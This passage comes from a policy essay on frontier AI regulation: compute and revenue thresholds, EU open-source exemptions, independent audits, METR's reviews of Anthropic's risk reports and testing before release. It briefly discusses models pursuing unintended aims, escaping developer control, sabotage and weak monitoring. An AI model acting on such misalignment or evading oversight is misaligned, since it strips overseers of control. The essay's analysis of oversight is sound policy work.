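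A fixed compute threshold goes out of date partly because chips get faster, which lets smaller companies reach it. In Andreessen Horowitz's published conversation *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, the investor Guido Appenzeller calls any number in a law "a time bomb". He says AI chips went from about 4 trillion operations per second to about 4 quadrillion in ten years. One chip at the higher speed would need almost 800 years to perform 10^26 operations. A chip a thousand times faster would need less than ten months.

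As chips get faster, smaller developers can more easily reach a training-compute threshold, which is a reason to raise it over time. But critics of SB 1047 pointed out that better training methods let dangerous models fall below the threshold, which is a reason to lower it. Lawmakers who promise to keep the threshold current still have to decide which problem worries them more.

A training-cost line starts from the same count and multiplies it by a price:

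training cost = operations ÷ (operations per second per chip × share of top speed achieved) × price per chip per second

If a developer pays $2 an hour to rent each chip of the kind Appenzeller describes and gets 40% of its top speed, a training run of 10^26 operations would take about 17 million chip-hours and cost about $35 million. A run of 10^25 operations would cost about $3.5 million. A well-funded startup could afford either.

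Costs become much harder to measure when several companies contribute to a model. Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, give the example of a DeepSeek model built on Meta's Llama. The final training run probably cost less than $1,000, but all the research behind the model at both companies probably cost close to $1 billion. Some proposals set the threshold at $100 million. The model would fall far below that if a regulator counted only the final run, but would exceed it nearly ten times over if the regulator counted all the research. A startup that builds on someone else's open-weight model may have no way to find out what the original cost. Training also gets cheaper each year, so a fixed cost threshold would miss a growing number of capable models.

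Revenue is easier to check, because companies already keep accounts. Inflation slowly lowers the real value of a fixed threshold such as the states' $500 million, and Anthropic's proposal adjusts for this. The larger problem is that revenue indicates which companies can afford to comply, but not which models need oversight. A laboratory might train a dangerous model years before it has many customers.

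A threshold based on capability would address the danger directly, and Anthropic suggests that one may make sense later if dangerous models become cheaper to train. But someone would have to test each model against the threshold, so a small developer might have to pay for tests to prove that it is exempt. Regulators would also have to agree on a measure. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that laboratories pace themselves partly by pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning trains it to solve problems and act as an assistant.

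Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, including that it doesn't reflect anything a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902, where lower is better) but scored lower on Anthropic's version of a general capability index (137 against 149), according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A limit on loss alone could have stopped the weaker model and let the stronger one through. Kaplan also warned that a developer could make its loss look worse with almost no downside, whereas lowering a general capability score would mean selling a worse product or lying. Kaplan and Pachocki were discussing voluntary limits, but a legal threshold would face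 the same problems.

### The investors' case

Andreessen Horowitz would prefer that lawmakers not regulate model development at all. *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025), by the firm's head of AI policy, compares AI to a hammer. The law punishes a person who attacks someone with a hammer but has no special rules for how companies make them. Perault also points out that Congress put no burdens on the basic protocols of the internet, while people who broke the law online remained liable. He would rather give prosecutors the money and training to enforce existing laws on fraud, discrimination and consumer protection.

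This works well for fraud, where a victim can complain and a court can order compensation. It works less well for catastrophic risks because, like Dickinson's proposal, it acts mainly after the harm. If a model escapes its developer's control, there may also be no criminal user to prosecute. Governments do regulate how companies make some dangerous products, including medical devices.

The firm's argument about fixed costs is stronger. Appenzeller, who sits in on startups' board meetings, describes companies of seven people, most with computer science PhDs and none with a background in law or policy. They spend much of their investors' money on computing. To write an impact report, they must hire staff or an outside firm, and the work slows them down against competitors. Meta or Google could give the same task to lawyers they already employ. Some companies this small raise more than $100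 million, so a threshold based only on compute could cover them.

The burden of compliance depends on the size of the project. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that complying with the EU AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and models, or add as much as 17% to development costs. €400,000 is about 17% of the cost of a €2.4 million project, but little more than 1% of the cost of a $35 million training run. Duties on frontier models, such as a yearly audit, may cost more, and a startup also loses time. Still, the fixed-cost argument is most persuasive for companies with cheap models, which the frontier laws already mostly don't cover.

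If lawmakers insist on a threshold, Appenzeller and Perault want it based on revenue, because a company with large sales can afford lawyers and auditors. They object to a Colorado proposal that exempted only developers with revenue of $5 million or less. They suggest considering much higher thresholds, such as the $100 billion one in a Texas proposal and the $550 billion cutoff in an antitrust bill aimed at the largest technology platforms. In 2025, a safety law with a $100 billion revenue threshold would have exempted every startup, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies most likely to build the models the law was meant to regulate.

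Even a $500 million revenue threshold causes problems for a16z's companies. The firm mentions one that reached that annual rate of sales after about 15 months with few employees, which would put it in the same category as Google under California's law. Perault is more concerned that startups be able to compete at the frontier. That is a legitimate aim, and competition among several developers has benefits of its own. But this aim means that some of the companies a16z wants to exempt intend to build models as capable as the leaders'.

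a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* does draw some distinctions based on the model itself. It accepts a short disclosure for base models, covering who built the model, its release date, intended uses, languages and terms of service. It would exempt "less powerful models", although deciding which models qualify requires some measure of compute or capability. It would also leave rules on model development to Congress, while states would regulate harmful uses.

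The firm's conduct partly matches its stated objection. The New York bill that its super PAC fought in 2025 based its thresholds on training costs. California's SB 53 used revenue to determine which developers faced its heavier duties, and the firm was not listed among the bill's opponents. This is weak evidence, since trade associations did most of the arguing against SB 53.

### The dispute over 10^25

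Anthropic's published proposal covers far fewer companies than its compute threshold implies. It would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory that hasn't started selling anything. An earlier Anthropic proposal set the revenue threshold at about $100 million, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*, so the company now exempts more of its smaller rivals. Raising the threshold is the opposite of what a developer trying to burden startups would do, but Anthropic gave up little by doing so because its main competitors are all well above both revenue figures.

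In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Stanciuc also reported that safety advocates called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, described the draft as the June proposal translated into legislative language. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes from that description in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and criticises both the bill's terms and the decision to circulate it.

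David Sacks, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, attacked the draft as too broad. He wrote on X that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On November 30 he added that the draft's threshold of 10^25 operations was about one-hundredth of the 10^27 he associated with leading models. His argument that the costs could give better-funded laboratories an advantage, reported in EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, applies the theory of raising rivals' costs to Anthropic.

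Sacks is right that 10^25 operations is no longer an unusual amount of computation, and a law that used only that threshold would burden startups. If the bill keeps the financial test in the published proposal, however, a startup with $50 million in revenue and a $200 million research budget would have no obligations, whatever models it trained. Most Silicon Valley companies will never spend $1 billion a year on AI research. The companies most at risk are the few that grow as fast as the one a16z described.

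A more reasonable worry is that the exemption might not last. Anthropic proposes that an agency review the criteria for covered developers at least once a year. If the agency could lower the financial threshold, it could bring startups under the rules without a vote in Congress, although Anthropic also asks for procedural and judicial limits on the agency's discretion. Congress could address this by writing the financial threshold into the statute and letting the agency adjust only the compute threshold.

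### Frontier models below 10^26

Four days after Sacks's second attack, Kaplan revealed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding that number in a single training run. If so, 10^25 is much closer to the frontier than Sacks supposed, though other companies' largest models may take as many operations as Sacks assumed.

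Whether those models fall outside the law depends on how each statute counts computation. California counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes along with the original training run, and New York's law uses almost identical language. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, confirmed that the company's figure also includes reinforcement learning and other later training, so it can fairly be compared with California's threshold. The EU Act counts the cumulative computation used in training, and its recitals (introductory explanatory notes) extend this to work such as generating synthetic training data. California's definition doesn't mention synthetic data, so a developer could use a lot of computation generating it without that work counting toward the threshold.

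A Claude model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is therefore not a "frontier model" in California. The law doesn't require Anthropic to publish a transparency report when it releases such a model, or to cover the model in its safety framework. Anthropic is still a frontier developer if it has trained at least one model above the threshold. Kaplan's word "most" suggests that it has, and Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on backslashN's post, finds the statement consistent with Anthropic's larger Fable and Mythos models having used more. Anthropic publishes reports on its models anyway, but a company that stopped doing so for models below the threshold would break no rule in California.

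The disclosure also supports Anthropic's position, because the company had been asking for a 10^25 threshold since June. The lower threshold would cover Anthropic's own models first, which is some evidence of concern. That evidence is limited because Anthropic already does most of what compliance would require for those models. A lower threshold could cost more for large rivals that train cheaper models and publish less about them.

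### Four models under each rule

Three hypothetical companies illustrate the effect of the thresholds. A closed laboratory earns $10 billion a year from AI and has trained a flagship model with 3 × 10^26 operations and a cheaper one with 5 × 10^25. An open-weight startup has trained one model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, earns $40 million and spends $300 million on research. A foreign developer has used 5 × 10^25 operations and earns only $20 million in the United States, but its parent company earns $50 billion worldwide and spends $2 billion a year on AI research.

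| Rule | Closed laboratory's flagship | Its cheaper model | Open-weight startup | Foreign developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Heavier duties | Company covered, model below the line | Basic duties only | Not covered |
| Great American AI Act draft | Heavier duties | Company covered, model below the line | Not covered | Not covered |
| EU AI Act | Strictest duties | Strictest duties | Strictest duties | Strictest duties if it offers the model in the EU |
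| Anthropic's proposal | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Covered through research spending |
| Revenue above $100 billion | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The startup trained a model more than twice as large as the foreign developer's, yet Anthropic's proposal covers only the foreign developer. Under the state laws, the startup must still publish a basic report and report critical safety incidents, but it doesn't need a safety framework. The EU does not relax its rules for the startup's size or open weights once the model's training passes 10^25 operations.

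California's revenue test includes affiliates and isn't limited to American sales, so even with low sales in the United States, the foreign developer would owe the heavier duties if it trained its next model with 2 × 10^26 operations. A state might still struggle to fine a company with no offices or assets in the country. If the model has open weights, Americans could download it even if the developer ignored the law. Appenzeller uses this to argue against regulating American developers, because they would bear the costs while users turned to Chinese models. The enforcement problem does limit what a state law can do, but it doesn't help decide what an American company should have to do before releasing a model.

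### The open-source exemption in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act also exempts some developers from certain duties because they publish their models. Under Article 53, the provider of an open-source general-purpose model does not have to keep technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. To qualify, the provider must use a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and must publish its weights and information about its architecture. The provider still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Article 2(12) separately exempts many open-source AI systems, but not those in high-risk uses.

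In July 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons and three other groups published a joint paper asking lawmakers to protect open-source development. Hugging Face hosts open models and GitHub, which Microsoft owns, hosts open code, so both had a commercial reason to want more of it, while Creative Commons is a nonprofit that has long promoted sharing. European developers such as Mistral later pressed for lighter duties on all general-purpose models. In the Act, lawmakers justified the open-source exemptions by saying that open source can contribute to research and innovation.

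Yew and colleagues examined how companies might use such exemptions to escape duties the Act was meant to impose on them. They call this "avoision", which means complying with a law's wording while defeating its purpose. The Act was still new and they found little evidence of companies doing this, so they looked for parallels elsewhere. Japan, for example, killed about 330 whales a year under a scientific research exemption in the international whaling rules. The researchers worry that a company could similarly claim the open-source or research exemption while keeping important details private and using its position against competitors.

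A company might publish a model's weights under an open licence, skip the documentation, keep its training methods secret and then earn money from a hosted version with better features. The Act's recitals are meant to prevent this by denying the exemption to models that the provider charges for or otherwise monetises, including through paid support. But many open-weight developers make money in ways that are hard to classify, such as renting out cloud computing that the model happens to run on. A company could also describe its work as research until the model was ready to sell, and only then start the paperwork.

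The EU's exemption of open-weight models from some documentation requirements probably reduces safety only slightly as currently written, because it covers only models without systemic risk and anyone can test a model whose weights are public. Testing doesn't reveal everything the documentation would, such as how the developer chose its training data. The compute threshold matters more than the exemption, because a capable model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations would not be classed as posing systemic risk unless the European Commission designated it as such.

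### Which exemptions leave capable models unwatched

Exempting startups that build applications reduces safety very little, since the company that trained the underlying model already has the legal duties. Startups that fine-tune an open-weight model are a harder case. Appenzeller asks whether such a company must count the original developer's operations along with its own, which could make a small firm count as a frontier developer. California avoids this by covering only developers that used enough computing themselves to meet its threshold. But removing a model's safeguards takes very little computing, so no law covers the altered version. Regulating thousands of fine-tuners would be unworkable, however, and checking the original model before its weights became public would address more of the danger.

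Exempting low-revenue developers from audits and safety frameworks is reasonable if their models are well behind the leaders, because larger companies will usually have tested models with similar abilities already. The case is weaker if a small developer's model is close to the frontier, and weakest if the developer publishes the weights, since it can't recall them. The state laws handle this better than Anthropic's proposal or the federal draft, because they give small developers basic duties that may take a few people a few weeks, while the other two require nothing of them. If a government wanted to know more, it could pay for the testing, which would spare the developer most of the fixed cost, though not the delay.

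The exemption that most weakens safety is the one shown in Kaplan's figures. The 10^26 compute threshold lets companies with billions of dollars in revenue leave some of the world's most capable models unreported. Fixed compliance costs don't justify this, because those companies already employ the necessary staff and do much of the work. Lawmakers could lower the threshold to 10^25 only for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. That would add no duties for smaller companies, though it would cover the rare startup whose sales pass $500 million within a year or two.

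## Independent audits of AI developers

California and New York mostly rely on companies above their thresholds to check whether their own safety documents match what they do. California's legislators removed an audit duty from SB 53 before they passed it. Illinois will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an outside auditor every year from January 2028. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to verification. Members of Congress, OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed national versions, which differ over what the outside reviewer should judge and how much say the developer has in choosing the reviewer.

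### What an auditor does

The FRONTIER Act, the House bill that grew out of the Great American AI Act draft, sets out the most detailed audit procedure. It would require a yearly audit of whether each large developer has followed its own safety framework. The developer would choose and pay the auditor, but neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The auditor could read unredacted documents, question staff and inspect systems, although the developer could require the work to be done on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying.

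The auditor then reports whether the developer substantially complied with the framework, explains any material departures and assesses the company's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a copy of the report within 30 days, with redactions for reasons such as trade secrets and security. A developer that breaks its framework can be fined up to $1 million for each day of the violation.

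An audit like this can only be as demanding as the developer's framework. Suppose a developer promises to ask every new model 50 questions about making pathogens. If the auditor confirms that the developer asked all 50, the developer passes, even if the questions are too easy to reveal a dangerous model. The FRONTIER Act would reduce this problem by having the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for frameworks.

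Companies can also write a less demanding document for the law to enforce. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode criticised Anthropic for adding a weaker "frontier compliance framework" to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its voluntary safety commitments. The compliance framework has no binding provisions on models that Anthropic uses only internally. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

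The FRONTIER Act would add an assessment of safety itself for the largest developers, defined as companies that, over three years, earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. They would have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO would assess whether the company's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, including the risk from internal use.

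That standard is hard to apply. A model might have expected benefits of $500 million and a small chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. If the chance is one in 100,000, the expected damage is $10 million and the model passes easily, but at one in 1,000 it is $1 billion and the model fails. Nobody can yet measure such probabilities reliably, so two competent organisations could reach opposite conclusions. Each IVO would propose its own methods when it applied for a licence, and Commerce would have to decide whether they were adequate.

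An IVO would report at least every six months, sending its findings to Commerce and the developer at the same time. The developer would then have 14 days to describe how it will correct any problems, and the IVO would have another seven to say whether those corrections are enough. Commerce would receive the developer's response and the IVO's opinion of it within 30 days of the original report. The bill sets fines for refusing access, missing these deadlines or misleading Commerce, but not directly for rejecting a recommended correction. Commerce would have to write rules on when a correction becomes compulsory. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours for a possible emergency order.

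### What companies and trade groups want

The table compares the main designs.

| Design | What the outsider judges | Who may do the work | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Whether the developer complied | Independent third party | Yearly from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act, audit | Whether the developer followed its framework | Competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | Yearly |
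| FRONTIER Act, verification | Whether its safeguards are adequate | Licensed organisation | At least every six months |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Whether the developer followed its framework | Independent auditor; CAISI tests the models separately | Yearly |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Whether the developer and its models pose catastrophic risks | Evaluators that register with Commerce and certify themselves | Periodically |

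The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have required every large frontier developer to have an IVO, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). Trahan's office argued that private organisations are more agile than a federal regulator. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, kept licensed verification but limited it to the largest companies.

OpenAI's proposal closely fits its commercial position, since the main new burden on the company would be an auditor who checks whether it follows its own framework. A government office that OpenAI knows well would still judge whether a model is safe. OpenAI may also sincerely prefer that a public body make that judgement, since a government office doesn't depend on developers for contracts.

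Anthropic's draft bill would have private evaluators make the judgement, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill. But the bill doesn't require evaluators to be licensed, or allow the Commerce Department to set standards for them later. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicts that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price.

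Salop and Scheffman's theory doesn't explain this draft well, because self-certified evaluators would be cheap for every developer and so wouldn't burden Anthropic's rivals. A wish to limit its own exposure explains the draft better, and so does distrust of the government. The Trump administration had already forced one of Anthropic's models off the market, and an administration that licenses evaluators could use the licences to favour or punish particular companies. Hashim accepts that Anthropic has been the target of a "capricious executive branch" but still thinks the bill puts its business interests ahead of safety. Congress could protect Anthropic from arbitrary decisions less drastically by keeping the licence and letting evaluators appeal to a court if Commerce refuses or revokes it.

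Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would override Illinois's law, so Congress could cancel the state's audits before they begin in 2028. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, said a bill that displaces state safety laws should at least create a federal system that "can evolve in time". Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the company would revise the preemption language and suggested later proposals would address some of the other criticisms.

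Google and Meta have accepted some outside scrutiny in practice. Both took part, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents working inside the companies. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) from METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models, describes the pilot. Taking part in a pilot is a smaller commitment than accepting a permanent duty, and it doesn't show that either company would support one. Technology trade associations opposed SB 53, and the device makers' association AdvaMed opposed new outside evaluation of AI in healthcare. Fathom, a group that advocates independent verification, welcomed the FRONTIER Act for creating a competitive marketplace of verifiers.

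### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's work with Anthropic shows what an outside judgement on safety can achieve without a law. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assessed the danger that its models could cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning by pursuing aims their developer did not intend. Anthropic argued that the risk was low because its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, known misalignment would probably cause little harm, severe unknown misalignment was unlikely, and its safeguards would probably limit much of the remaining risk.

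Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined that argument for METR in October. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. They did not have free access to Anthropic's systems, which an IVO would have under the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's feedback and did not change its conclusions.

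METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because its models' abilities were still limited, not because of its safeguards or alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so readers could not see all the evidence behind METR's judgement.

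An audit that only checked whether Anthropic kept its promises would probably have missed most of this. An auditor who found that Anthropic had published the risk report it promised would have had little to object to. METR's reason for agreeing that the risk is low also matters more than the agreement itself. If the risk is low mainly because the models' capabilities are limited, the conclusion could stop being true as soon as Anthropic trains a more capable model.

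Anthropic then gave METR much more access. On October 15, it announced that six METR staff would have company hardware and office space and could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessment team. Anthropic also said it could not veto publication of their risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, a Japanese news article). In September, Amodei had called for every frontier company to accept embedded evaluators like these. This is another case of a company asking others to do what it does itself, although Anthropic promised the access before anyone required it, and the access carries real commercial risks.

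METR released two more publications on November 5. It had studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, using a private version of the August report and extensive unpublished data. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models could plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This shows that a compliance audit can't always avoid judging safety. If a framework requires extra precautions after a threshold, the auditor has to decide whether the company reached it, and the two may read the same evidence differently.

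The greater access came with more secrecy. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and state which important evidence was missing. Anthropic's reason makes sense on safety grounds, since faster rivals could make AI more dangerous, but the redactions would also protect a trade secret. Outsiders can't tell which motive mattered more. The FRONTIER Act would let officials read unredacted IVO reports and settle disputes over redactions.

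METR's criticism has already changed what Anthropic publishes. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk of automated research. METR then updated its review, anticipating changes to the public report. Its earlier review of a March report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 had found that Anthropic generally represented its evidence clearly. Outside review can therefore improve a company's reasoning without legal penalties, if the company cares about the reviewer's opinion.

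The critic SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is not meaningfully independent and has only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. Gyges also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. METR's published disagreements with Anthropic are evidence that it is not simply loyal to the company, but they don't answer the objection about its authority, which only a law could resolve.

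### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Most of the proposed safeguards on evaluators' independence deal with money, but they leave developers with a large incentive to hire lenient evaluators. Suppose a strict evaluator would make a developer delay its new model in one year out of four, a lenient one would do so in one year out of 20, and each delay costs $100 million in sales. Hiring the lenient evaluator saves the developer an average of $20 million a year. A ban on payment by results doesn't remove this incentive, because the developer saves that amount even when both evaluators charge the same fixed fee. Evaluators know this, and a strict one may soften its findings to keep the client.

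The FRONTIER Act partly counters this with licences. Commerce would have to revoke an IVO's licence if the models it verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the IVO had warned of the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. That would give IVOs a reason to report problems early. Commerce could also order a new assessment to check an earlier one. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether IVOs were independent and numerous enough.

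Under other provisions, an IVO could not be sued over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, few organisations might accept the work, because a single disaster could bankrupt them. But immunity also gives IVOs one less reason to be careful, so the quality of their assessments would depend more on Commerce's willingness to revoke licences.

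Random assignment would deal with lenient evaluators more directly. If an agency assigned an evaluator to each developer by lot, developers could not save money by picking an easy one, and evaluators could not win more work by being lenient. A pooled fund would also end developers' direct payments to evaluators. Congress could finance it with the registration fees that the FRONTIER Act would charge large developers, although the bill uses those fees only to run the register. Random assignment has drawbacks, since new evaluators would have to learn each company's systems and more outsiders would see its secrets. Longer assignments, perhaps of three years, would reduce both problems. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act both let developers choose their evaluators.

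Independence can also conflict with expertise, because people who understand frontier models well enough to judge them have often worked with the companies, or with people who do. A strict reading of the FRONTIER Act's requirement that IVOs be independent of the AI industry might exclude the best evaluators, while a loose reading would allow the ties that Gyges criticises. Commerce could publish its staffing rules and require evaluators to withdraw from particular cases, as accountants do.

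Organisations that promote auditing also have a stake in how it is set up. Mandatory verification would create a market for auditors, and licensing would protect those who already met its conditions from cheaper competitors. Fathom and AVERI support the kind of system in which their ideas, and perhaps their staff, would matter most. This could affect their judgement even if neither seeks a profit. Their criticism of unlicensed auditors still holds, though, because developers have a reason to choose lenient auditors whatever the critics' interests.

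### Whether audits keep newcomers out

A mandatory audit is a fixed cost, so it could burden newcomers while the leading laboratories easily afford it. The revenue thresholds address most of this concern. In Illinois, a startup below the revenue threshold could train an enormous model and still not need an auditor. Thresholds based on computation alone would protect startups much less. Only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

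The FRONTIER Act would cover smaller developers. It would require a yearly audit of those that, over the previous three years, earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI. A newcomer that earns $30 million a year and spends $400 million a year on AI would be exempt in Illinois but would need a federal audit. If the audit and the staff time for it cost $5 million, that would be a little over 1% of the newcomer's yearly AI spending, which is unlikely to stop a company that can afford to train a frontier model. Commerce could raise these thresholds but not lower them, so extending the requirement to smaller startups would take a new law.

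Delays in hiring an auditor might hurt newcomers more than audit fees. A company would have only 90 days after crossing the threshold to hire one, and the few qualified auditors may already be working for the established laboratories. The FRONTIER Act allows for this shortage in its verification requirement, which begins a year after Commerce first licenses an IVO with capacity for new work, but it makes no such allowance for the yearly audit. Exempt startups may also feel pressure to pay for audits to reassure cautious customers.

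The compute threshold could also favour established companies. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer's framework must apply to every model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the audit checks compliance with that framework. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan disclosed in December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were trained with fewer, so a yearly audit could miss them unless Anthropic chose to include them. A newcomer with less efficient training methods might need more than 10^26 operations to build a weaker model, and the audit would cover that model if the newcomer met the financial tests.

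## Testing before release and the power to block it

Audits happen on a schedule, so a developer could release a dangerous model months before its next audit. Testing each new model before release closes that gap, but how much it constrains developers depends on what happens after a bad result. In June 2026, the Trump administration, OpenAI and Anthropic took three different positions on this within nine days.

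### Voluntary tests, compulsory tests and vetoes

The version now in use is the weakest. Under the executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, developers can choose to give the government access to a new frontier model up to 30 days before its wider release (Washington Examiner, *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*, 2026). The National Security Agency (NSA) runs the classified benchmarks (Ropes & Gray, 2026), and the order deals mainly with cybersecurity. The order does not stop a developer from releasing a model that tests badly or whose tests are unfinished after 30 days. CAISI also tests models for cyber, biological and chemical risks under voluntary agreements with major developers (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

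Trump had planned to sign a broader order on May 21 but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). If so, those calls may have influenced US testing policy more than any comment letter did.

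OpenAI's blueprint would require testing of the most capable models, but developers would not have to follow the resulting recommendations. CAISI would examine a model's capabilities, safeguards and remaining risks, then recommend changes. The developer would publish the findings and its response, and would still decide whether to release the model. Congress would set a deadline for the test. If CAISI missed it for lack of staff, hardware or time, the developer could release the model without penalty.

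That last rule makes the strength of the test depend on CAISI's budget. Suppose CAISI has 30 days per model and enough staff to test four models a month. If developers submit ten in one month, six can legally go on sale untested. To avoid scrutiny, a developer could submit its model in a busy month or lobby against CAISI's funding. But if the rule held every model until CAISI finished, an understaffed office could stall the whole industry. Congress could let CAISI extend the deadline once for models that showed specific warning signs in early tests.

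Anthropic proposed in June that an agency should be able to block or reverse a release. Its chief executive, Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares the idea to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify a new type of airliner before it carries passengers. The mechanism in Anthropic's framework is looser than that. Developers would test their own models, and an independent evaluator would then give its own assessment of the risks. The agency could act if it found one of four violations:

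- The developer has not completed or published the required reports or evaluation.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a stake in the outcome.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on further model releases until the developer fixes the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on access to a model already in use. Developers would not need permission to release a model. The evaluator would review the developer's latest risk report, which is required only every six months, so a model could be on sale for months before the review appeared. The main threat is to the developer's next model, so the power is closer to a product recall than to FAA certification.

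| Design | Who tests | What they look for | If the test isn't finished | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | NSA and other agencies | Mainly cyber abilities | Developer may release | Nobody, under the order itself |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | Severe risks, safeguards and remaining risk | Developer may release | Nobody |
| Anthropic's June framework | Developer, then an independent evaluator | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, automated research | Counts as a violation | An agency, or a court at its request |
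| Amodei's November principles | Government agencies or bodies they license | Biological, cyber, loss-of-control and other national security risks | Not specified | The government, which could also stop internal training |

If a test is unfinished, OpenAI would let the developer go ahead, while Anthropic would give the agency grounds to act against the developer. But Anthropic also suggests ways to limit the agency, and one of them could take away much of its power. Under that option, the agency could act only on the four violations, not on its own view of the risk. If the developer and a friendly evaluator both reported a low risk, the agency would have to accept the result even if its own experts disagreed.

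### How Anthropic came to ask for a veto

Anthropic supported only transparency rules in 2025, and Amodei attributes this to uncertainty about the risks rather than to cost. He argues that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the worst risks would take or how to test for them, so detailed rules might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Under his approach, developers would first disclose what they were finding, and lawmakers could use that evidence to write narrower rules later. This position is consistent with the company's letter on SB 1047, and also with how little the company would have had to change to comply with rules on publishing documents.

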